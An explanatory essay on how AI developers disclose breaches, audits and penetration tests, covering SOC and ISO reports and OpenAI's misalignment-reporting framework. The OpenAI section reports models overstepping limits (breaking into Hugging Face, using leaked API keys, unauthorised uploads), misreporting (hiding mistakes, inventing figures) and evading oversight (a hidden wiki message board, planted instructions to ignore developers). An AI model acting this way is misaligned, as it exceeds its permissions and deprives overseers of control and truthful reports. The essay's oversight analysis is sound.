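# Security disclosure by AI developers: publishing breaches, audits and penetration tests

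## What can be disclosed about a developer's security, and to whom

Security disclosure is the release of information about how an organization protects its systems and about failures of that protection. Companies in most industries do some of this, such as showing certificates to customers, giving audit reports to business partners, and notifying people whose data has been stolen. Disclosure by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI and Anthropic), matters to more people because a theft from one of these companies could harm people who have never been its customers.

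### What a developer has to protect

The best known of a developer's secrets are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves still need computers to run the copy, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and they need the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer imposes on ordinary users. Outsiders care mainly because, if a model can help someone attack computer networks or misuse biotechnology, the developer's safeguards don't apply to the copy, and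 nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Training code and methods are a second target, and probably harder to guard than weights. Weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few locked-down servers, but a method may be short enough to explain in a conversation or read off a screen. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival who steals current methods therefore saves considerable time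 and hardware. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence work and weaknesses in a developer's personnel and processes as highly feasible routes for attackers of every capability.

Developers also hold unreleased models, whose existence may be confidential, and customer data, such as the documents that a company feeds into a chatbot. Customer data has shaped security paperwork more than anything else. The accountant Bourke (2016) points out in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* that a company that gives personal information to an outside service stays responsible for it even if the breach happens at the service. The company therefore asks the service for evidence of its security, and an industry of auditors and testers supplies it. As a result, someone worried about stolen weights gets documents that accountants and certifiers designed to address concerns about customer data.

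RAND also observed that a security team knows a great deal it cannot responsibly tell outsiders, but that if nobody outside can judge its work, one team's idiosyncratic view of the threats may have consequences far beyond the company.

### Breaches, exposures and incidents that models cause

A security breach is unauthorized access to a developer's own systems, weights, code or data, whether directly or through a supplier. Even a small organization can depend on many suppliers. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), an audit report on a Californian nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, lists twelve outside products and services that METR uses to build, run and secure its testing platform, including Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Slack and a password manager. METR's most sensitive category of data includes the performance, identity or existence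 of models that its partners have not yet released, so an intruder at METR could learn of an unannounced model without touching the developer's network.

An accidental exposure is a mistake by a developer that lets outsiders reach confidential material without an attack. An engineer might leave a storage folder open to the internet or accidentally publish source code with a software update. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about more everyday cases, such as a researcher revealing a training method in a conference talk or over dinner.

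A model-caused incident is one in which a developer's AI model acts without authorization, for example by entering another organization's systems. The incident harms someone other than the developer, which may have lost nothing.

A promise to disclose one of these does not cover the others. A developer that promises to publish all security breaches could leave internal documents on an open server, say nothing, and still keep its promise, because nobody broke in. It could also stay silent about a model that got into a stranger's network. Similarly, a developer may write at length about its models' misbehaviour without telling the public whether anyone has stolen their weights. The categories do overlap. If a model copied its own weights out of the company without authorization, that would be both a breach and a model-caused incident, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is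 a breach when an outsider downloads a file that a developer left open by mistake. A developer that promises to disclose "incidents" without defining the term can settle these questions in private.

### The documents

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is a certifier's statement that a company's security management system meets the international standard, within a stated scope. The system is largely organizational: the company assesses its risks, chooses controls, trains its staff, audits itself and repeats the process. ISO, the standards body, counts 93 controls in the 2022 edition and describes certification as a voluntary step that companies often take to assure customers, partners and regulators. O'Reilly's *Certification Process* explains that the assessment is done by independent certifiers accredited by a national authority. *Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management*,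 from the certifier BSI, describes a first stage that checks whether the required procedures and controls exist and a second that checks whether they work. The certificate then lasts three years, with regular visits during that time. The company being assessed hires and pays the certifier, and its management sets the scope, which may be a single business unit. A supplier's certificate does not extend to its customers. For example, AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* says that the certificate held by Amazon's cloud division covers specified services and data centres, and that using them does not make a customer certified.

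A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on whether a company's controls meet a set of trust criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards, and certified accountants carry out the examinations, according to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*. The criteria fall under five headings (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and the company picks which headings apply. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the accountant's tests and their results. METR's report is a Type 1, in which the firm Insight Assurance judged the design of METR's security controls as of 1 August 2025. The firm signed it in December. The company being examined ordinarily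 hires and pays the accountant, though professional rules require the accountant to be independent. This arrangement is open to suspicion, and the AICPA has said that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor in the SOC trade.

According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 report is intended only for the company's management and for outsiders who know enough about the system to understand the findings: customers, prospective customers, business partners, their advisers, and regulators. Insight Assurance's report on METR includes a clause to this effect. METR still hosts the full report on its own website, so a restriction on use does not always keep a report private.

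A SOC 3 report is a short version of a SOC 2 Type 2 report for general publication. According to Bourke, the accountant covers the same subject matter but leaves out the tests and their results, the company describes its system in less detail, and anyone may read and share the report. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3 Report* (2023) contains management's assertion, the boundaries of the system, the main promises to customers, and the accountant's opinion.

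Accountants also offer a less familiar examination called SOC for Cybersecurity. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* describes the resulting report as suitable for general readers, such as analysts and investors. By default the examination covers the whole organization's security programme, whereas a SOC 2 examination usually covers only the systems that provide a service. Companies therefore already have a format for telling the public about their security as a whole, though they can narrow the scope.

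A penetration test is an authorized attempt by specialists to break into a defined set of systems, after which they write a report of their findings. According to the British government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the test also helps the owner understand how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness. Some schemes set minimum requirements for the report. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), for example, prescribes a structure and the least that each section should contain. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the customer as the organization that contracts with the testing company. In most cases the owner of the systems is the customer, so it pays for the test, receives the report and decides who else sees it. Full reports are rarely shared widely because they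 can show an attacker how to break in.

Companies that commission a penetration test share a summary letter, often called a letter of attestation, rather than the full report. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, says its clients mostly share these letters with auditors, customers and prospective customers. The contents vary widely. MDSec's *Letter of Attestation* (2025) names the client, the software firm Sophos, gives the dates of the work (11 November 2024 to 7 January 2025), and counts the findings: none critical, none high, three medium, two low and five informational. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, for one of its marketing products, covers the tests performed and their scope but omits the findings.

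### The four audiences

A developer can disclose security information to the public, to customers under a confidentiality agreement, to governments, or to other developers. Information made public also reaches attackers and cannot be taken back. Customers get more detail, usually through a trust centre, a company web page that lists certificates and gives security documents to approved readers. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offered the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to anyone, but its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report only to readers with an account. Anthropic directs people who want copies of its compliance documents to a similar portal. A customer who reads a report under a confidentiality agreement can ask questions or take business elsewhere, but generally cannot discuss the report in public.

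Governments can also receive information in confidence and, unlike customers, can investigate and compare a report with what their intelligence services know. Other developers can use the information because the same attackers are likely to target them next, perhaps through the same suppliers. But they are competitors, which limits what a developer wants to tell them.

| Document or notice | Public | Customers under a confidentiality agreement | Governments | Other developers |
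|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Often | Yes | Yes | Where it is public |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 or 2 | Rarely | Yes, on request | Regulators, on request | Only as customers or partners |
| SOC 3 report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full penetration-test report | Rarely | Sometimes | If a regulator asks | Rarely |
| Penetration-test summary letter | Sometimes | Yes, on request | On request | Only as customers or partners |
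| Notice of a security breach | By choice, or if a law requires it | If it touches their data | If a law requires it | Informally, if at all |
| Notice of an accidental exposure or model-caused incident | Mostly by choice | If it touches them | If a law covers the event | Informally, if at all |

The upper rows mostly concern products that customers buy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the eight enterprise products and two government products that the company's audits cover. It has no separate entry for the systems on which OpenAI trains models or stores weights. Some of the same controls may well protect those systems too, but a reader cannot tell from the list.

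### Commitments, practices and duties

A disclosure commitment is a published promise to disclose a stated kind of event or document. A practice is something a company does regularly without having promised to. For example, Salesforce posted penetration-test summaries in August 2025 and August 2026, so a customer might reasonably expect another in August 2027, but the pattern alone doesn't commit Salesforce to posting one. A legal duty binds a company whether or not it has promised anything, and a public authority can enforce it. Outsiders can easily confuse the three because each may lead a company to publish the same document on the same web page. The difference matters when disclosure becomes embarrassing, because a company can end a practice without explanation but loses at least some credibility if anyone notices that it has dropped a commitment.

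Whether anyone can notice depends on how the company wrote the promise. A checkable commitment has:

- a defined trigger, meaning the event or date that sets the obligation going;
- a deadline, counted from that trigger;
- a named audience;
- minimum content, so that a single reassuring sentence does not count as a report;
- someone who can tell when the company has broken it.

In the White House's 2023 document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, several AI companies voluntarily agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks and on attempts to circumvent safeguards. This commitment names two audiences but sets no deadline and specifies no event that would require disclosure, so a company could satisfy it by joining a forum and exchanging good practice. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access and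 watching for insider threats, but they did not commit to telling anyone if the weights were stolen. Their promise to publish a report on every significant new public model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results, is much easier to check. The model's launch triggers the report, and everyone can see the launch, so a missing report is conspicuous even without a deadline.

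Specifying the minimum content of a disclosure matters. A developer that promised "a summary of our annual penetration test" could keep the promise with a letter like MDSec's, which states how many serious vulnerabilities the testers found. It could also keep it with a letter like Salesforce's, which describes the kind and scope of the tests but includes nothing about the results.

Outsiders can check a promise to publish audit reports more easily than a promise to disclose breaches. Audit reports cover regular periods, so a gap would be visible. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025, for example, ends on 30 June, and the next begins on 1 July. Breaches have no schedule, so if a developer has promised to disclose them and discloses none, outsiders cannot tell whether there were none, the developer failed to detect one, or it kept quiet. Checking the promise requires someone else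 who is in a position to know, such as an auditor with access to the incident log, a regulator who can inspect, an employee prepared to speak or, failing those, the attacker.

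## What AI developers have promised and what they publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek build many of the world's most capable AI models. None of the eight appears to have promised to tell the public about every security breach or to release its penetration-test reports, even redacted. Most hold certificates for the products they sell and show audit reports to customers who ask. OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for publishing misbehaviour by its own models, but this is not a promise to disclose security breaches.

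### OpenAI's procedure for misbehaving models

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with six reports on models that had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. The company was under pressure at the time. In July its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, had also just reported that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a separate group of agents that used a wiki as a message board. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited to report several cases together, or had put them in the documentation for a new model.

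Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that OpenAI uses the word broadly, for behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Members of the safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. They assign the case to one of three tracks.

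| Track | Cases | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | No fixed deadline |

According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. ("Responsible disclosure" usually means giving the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before describing the flaw publicly.) If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership. Each published report should explain what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company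 will do next.

### Whether the procedure covers break-ins at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote the procedure for "instances of model misalignment", so it doesn't cover a breach in which an intruder copies weights with a stolen password.

The six initial reports fit this reading, because in each of them the model is the one that misbehaves:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family, OpenAI's most capable line, wrote instructions into the summaries it uses to continue its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
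- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model that had been asked for earnings figures searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use), used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting services, without asking the user, so that they could cite them or run an image search.
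- Models in separate training exercises used OpenAI's internal software repository to pass each other requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

The uploads resemble accidental exposures, and OpenAI reported them because a model was responsible. If an employee had uploaded the same workbook by mistake, the procedure would not have applied.

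Some cases would be harder to classify. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a web page, and an OpenAI agent reads them and hands over internal files. This is arguably misalignment, because the agent departed from its instructions, but it is also a security breach, because an outsider obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. OpenAI's staff would have to choose how to handle it, and their choice could decide whether the public hears about it. They have already faced a similar choice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in with a conventional security response because a third party had suffered, but regarded the wiki episode as a research finding.

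OpenAI has said publicly that it was working on ways to report "safety, security, and misalignment incidents" to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The plan is still a proposal, and the reports would not go to the public.

### How easily outsiders could check it

The procedure does well on audience and content. OpenAI has said that the reports are for the public and has listed what they should contain, so one reassuring sentence would not meet its own description.

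The deadlines are less firm than they look. Fried and Sabin write that OpenAI will publish within six or 12 business days, whereas Gulf News writes that it aims to. If Gulf News is right, OpenAI could miss a deadline without breaking a promise. Larger investigations have no deadline, and OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face break-in would have been handled as one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI is therefore more likely to take longer to report an incident that harms an outsider than one in which a model fudged a summary. It has a decent reason to take longer over the details, since the victim may need time to repair its systems and the facts may be in dispute. But it could have set a deadline for a short first notice, which is currently optional, and left only the full report open-ended.

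The trigger is the weakest part, because nothing has to be published until an employee has noticed something, flagged it and persuaded reviewers, and outsiders can't see any of these steps. One of the six reports includes an upload from October 2025, which the public learned of about eleven months later. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may not have noticed the upload until the spring, or it may have described the period loosely. Either way, a reader who sees a report "within six business days" can't tell how long ago the model misbehaved unless OpenAI gives the date.

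OpenAI's own employees are best placed to notice a broken promise. Under the procedure, they appeal to senior leadership, who may have the most to lose from publication. An employee could still go to a regulator or a journalist, but that would be outside the procedure.

OpenAI also warns that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often models misbehave. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework that set explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, although reports under that code go to a regulator.

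### Where OpenAI reports a security breach

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes what the company does after a break-in and explains how it meets its obligations under Californian law and the European code. OpenAI has two internal emergency plans. Its AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers a broad range of safety incidents, and its Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable".

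The framework describes the safety plan in most detail. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge whether it qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team contains it and investigates its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then considers whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable, including under any voluntary commitments". OpenAI says it will make any legally required report to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines".

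OpenAI firmly promises to inform authorities only as the law requires, and it decides whether telling the public is advisable. Its process already refers to voluntary commitments, so a promise to publish breaches would fit within it if OpenAI made one.

Under the framework, news of a theft might also get out indirectly, through the Safety and Security Model Report that OpenAI writes for each model it covers. The report describes the model's risks and the measures against them. For models that fall under European law, OpenAI says it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. A theft of weights could well do that. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to publish the later updates.

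OpenAI describes its security measures fairly specifically for a public document. It encrypts unreleased weights in storage and when they move between machines, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access, and limits how fast anyone can query the model's parameters. It also screens and trains staff, and watches for unusual activity by insiders. It says that internal and external assessments, including penetration tests, SOC 2 Type 2 audits and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, validate these controls. Readers have to take the validation largely on trust, because OpenAI does not commit in the framework to publishing the assessments, even in redacted or summary form.

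In the same framework, OpenAI promises to publish any material change to the document, with a justification, within 30 days. This promise specifies what OpenAI must publish and when, so anyone who compares two versions can check whether OpenAI kept it. A promise to publish a summary of the annual penetration test within 30 days of receiving it would be little harder to write.

### What OpenAI publishes about its security by choice

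OpenAI's *Security* news page listed nine posts between 4 August and 30 September 2026. Two concerned incidents caused by models: the Hugging Face break-in and cyber evaluations by third parties. One described a distillation campaign, in which outsiders use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The other six covered the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models and programmes to help defenders. No title announced an intrusion into OpenAI. There may have been none to announce, and the company has published such notices before, such as one in November 2025 about a breach at Mixpanel, a web analytics supplier.

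OpenAI has also published some results of outside security testing. In September 2025 it described its work with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and CAISI's British counterpart. The account included flaws that government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Most companies say less about a test, but this account concerned a product on sale, and OpenAI chose which examples to share.

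Members of the public who find flaws face tighter restrictions. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* required researchers to keep the details confidential until the company's security team authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of each report. Anyone who came across source code or model weights had to stop testing, delete what they had and report at once. OpenAI promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy, which gives them good reason to wait. This arrangement is common in the software industry and protects users while engineers repair the flaw. It also lets OpenAI decide when, and to some extent whether, a finding becomes public.

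OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. By default, OpenAI reports these privately to whoever maintains the software. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything about its own systems.

### The four outside assessors

Independent assessors could in principle make up for a company's silence, since they may see things it would rather not publish. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

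All four examine the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them, and none is responsible for finding out whether outsiders have broken into OpenAI.

Apollo Research has the most fully described assignment. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing both times on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training. Goodfire will analyse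 what happens inside models during training so that OpenAI can spot and correct unwanted behaviour.

Apollo's terms for publication are also the clearest. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

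These rules would work well for redacted penetration-test reports. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a technical detail or an embarrassing failure. An assessor who is allowed to describe the effect of the redactions can at least tell readers how much to trust the rest of the report.

The publicly known arrangements for the others are less detailed. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. OpenAI has promised, in general terms, reports from this first phase of assessments.

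Critics mostly complain about access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that several researchers say the agreements fall well short of that. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

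Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disputes that the assessments are independent. It reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine isn't neutral, because its publisher has sued OpenAI, but the companies' own announcements describe these restrictions.

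The criticism is fair, but thezvi is probably right that the agreements are also a real gain and that credible assessors are doing useful work. Apollo had four months, much longer than the six days on site that outside researchers had after the Hugging Face break-in. The lack of Slack access may be the most important limit for detecting security breaches, because employees are likely to discuss an intrusion there long before anyone writes a report about it, and an assessor studying training data will not come across it.

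### OpenAI's agreement with Cathedral Systems

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had arranged for researchers from Cathedral Systems, a young security company, to work alongside its teams during an internal "security sprint", a short period of concentrated work on finding and fixing weaknesses. The researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities and test existing protections, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. In a previous sprint, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to this work. It also more than quadrupled the rewards it pays members of the public who find serious flaws.

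TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes the target as OpenAI's AI infrastructure, so the work is more directly relevant to protecting weights than anything the four assessors will do. Yet neither TechRadar nor The Tribune mentions a plan to publish the results, lists the systems in scope, or says whether Cathedral will write a report of its own. If its researchers just pass problems to the engineers sitting next to them, there may never be a document to publish, even in redacted form.

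| Organization | What it examines at OpenAI | What the public has been promised |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions explained |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Reports from the first phase, in general terms |
| Transluce | Gaps in alignment tests late in training | Reports from the first phase, in general terms |
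| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Publication of discoveries |
| Cathedral Systems | Infrastructure and existing defences | No promise found |

OpenAI could publish something useful about Cathedral's work at little risk, because a summary letter like the one MDSec wrote for Sophos would contain almost nothing an attacker could use.

Cathedral's recent history shows that news of a successful test can come out without disaster. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, Cathedral's researchers got into several of Anthropic's internal environments, used for sales, human resources and IT, through software from other companies. They were working under a programme that invites researchers to look for flaws, so this was closer to a penetration test than to a security breach. Anthropic said that the researchers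 had not compromised conversations with its model Claude, its source code or its model weights. The public thus learned that a skilled team could enter through a supplier, which a certificate would not have revealed. It also learned where Anthropic says the team stopped, though nobody outside can check that account.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, the company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, including some to security. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public versions of the Risk Reports. A serious theft would presumably change the assessment of risk, so a Risk Report would be a natural place to mention one.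 But a promise to assess risk doesn't oblige Anthropic to list breaches, and it could discuss the danger of theft in general without mentioning a particular case. Like OpenAI, it has written a separate compliance framework for California's law, and incident reports under that law go to the state.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may also consider telling other outside organizations. This provision applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, so it would not cover the theft of a less dangerous model's weights. Google DeepMind also recommends a security level for each kind of dangerous capability, with reference to a RAND scale, but these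 levels are targets, and the company has not undertaken to publish evidence that it meets them.

Microsoft and Meta published frameworks in February 2025. Under Microsoft's framework, models with more dangerous capabilities get stronger protection for their weights. Meta says it would limit access to a model at its highest risk level to a small number of experts and protect the model against hacking and theft. In August 2025 xAI set a goal of preventing a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. These statements all describe how well a company intends to protect itself, and none of them promises to tell the public if that protection fails.

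Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released the weights of important models for anyone to download. No one needs to steal those weights, but all three companies still have customer data, training methods and unreleased models to protect.

Certificates are much more common than promises. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001 certification, SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems. Mistral has listed ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 on its trust centre, and xAI has told customers they can see evidence of its SOC 2 Type 2 audit after signing a confidentiality agreement. Google and Microsoft have the most security documentation because they run large cloud businesses. Google Cloud lets anyone download its SOC 3 report, and Microsoft's portal offers audit and penetration-test reports to customers who sign in. Like OpenAI's product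 audits, these documents cover services for customers, and they may contain little information about who at Google DeepMind can copy the weights of its next model.

In the table, "none found" means no such promise has turned up, which is weaker evidence than a company's statement that it won't publish. "Not established" means the available evidence is inconclusive. The OpenAI row is current to November 2026. Most of the other entries rely on frameworks and product pages from 2025 and early 2026, which the companies may have changed since.

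| Developer | Promise to make breaches public | Promise to release audit or penetration-test reports | Certificates and audits | Open to all | On request or with an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None found; promises legally required reports to authorities | None found | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| Anthropic | None found | None found | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 Types 1 and 2 | Redacted Risk Reports | Copies of compliance documents |
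| Google DeepMind | None found; aims to tell governments about some dangerous capabilities | None found | Google Cloud: ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, SOC 3 | Google Cloud's SOC 3 report | Google Cloud's SOC 2 report |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | Cloud services: ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | Not established | Audit and penetration-test reports for cloud services |
| Meta | None found | None found | Not established | Not established | Not established |
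| xAI | None found | None found | SOC 2 Type 2 | Not established | Evidence of the SOC 2 audit |
| Mistral | None found | None found | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 Type 2 | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Not established | Not established | Not established |

None of the eight developers appears to have promised not to publish breaches or reports. The explicit promises of silence come from customers who sign a confidentiality agreement to read an audit report, and from researchers who agree to wait for OpenAI's permission before they describe a flaw. Any of the developers could publish a redacted penetration-test report without going back on anything it has said, provided that the testing company agreed.

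## The case for telling the public

One argument for publication is that a stolen model could harm people who were never the developer's customers. They can't read an audit report on a trust centre or take their business to a safer company. They can put pressure on developers only through the press, public opinion and the law, and for that they need public information. A developer also pays the full cost of better security but bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has reason to spend too little. Bad publicity after a breach adds to the developer's own losses, which gives it more reason to spend on security.

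Disclosure also lets others learn from a failure. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), incident reporting has contributed to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power by helping companies and regulators identify recurring risks. This supports reporting more than publication, since much of the reporting in those industries is confidential.

Advocates of publication reply that confidential channels work better when publicity is a real possibility. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), repeating a point he first made in 2007, argues that responsible disclosure of software flaws became normal only because researchers used to publish everything, and that it remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". Any competent stranger might find and publish a flaw, but often only the thief and the company know about a breach,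 and sometimes only the thief does. The threat of publicity is therefore weaker for breaches unless a promise or a law creates it.

These arguments don't require developers to publish everything. Detailed findings could help attackers, so it is more defensible to ask for a public notice of each breach and for audit and test reports with the dangerous details removed.

### Grading developers from outside

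Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched a scorecard of AI companies in 2024 and rebuilt it from scratch the next year. On the new version of his website, AI Lab Watch (2025), he listed what companies should do, collected public information about what they were doing, and scored seven of them.

Two of his seven categories are relevant here. Under "Prep for extreme security", which made up 12% of the total, a company should be ready to protect its weights and code even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. Under "Risk info sharing", which made up 8%, companies should share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but keep some capabilities research to themselves.

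In July 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest security score, at 5%. Anthropic scored 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. Four of the companies scored higher on sharing information, with Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 32%, xAI at 28% and Google DeepMind at 13%. The other three scored zero. The security scores hadn't changed by September 2025, when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site.

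A company could have much better security than most businesses and still score zero on this scale, because Stein-Perlman was measuring preparation against the strongest attackers in the world. In a post on AI Lab Watch, he also pointed out that a company's plans are not "self-implementing". When its models become dangerous enough to need better security, the company may not have that security in place or be able to implement it. If he is right, publishing a plan is a poor substitute for publishing evidence that the company has carried it out.

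After launching the first version of his scorecard, Stein-Perlman agreed with a reader's impression that Google's security was better than the scorecard suggested. He said it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and asked for suggestions. The reader mentioned that Google used physical security keys, which other companies didn't reliably use, but was unsure what a good checklist would include. Another critic thought the security scores looked reversed, because big technology companies had spent years learning to protect valuable systems and the startups had not.

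He was no more confident about the rebuilt version. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

His difficulty is an argument for disclosure. He had spent far longer on the public evidence than most customers or politicians ever will, and he still couldn't give Google's security a score he believed. But it's also a reason to be careful about what to ask for, because if companies earn points for documents that are easy to count, a startup with several certificates may outscore a company that is much harder to break into.

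### Promises that nobody could check

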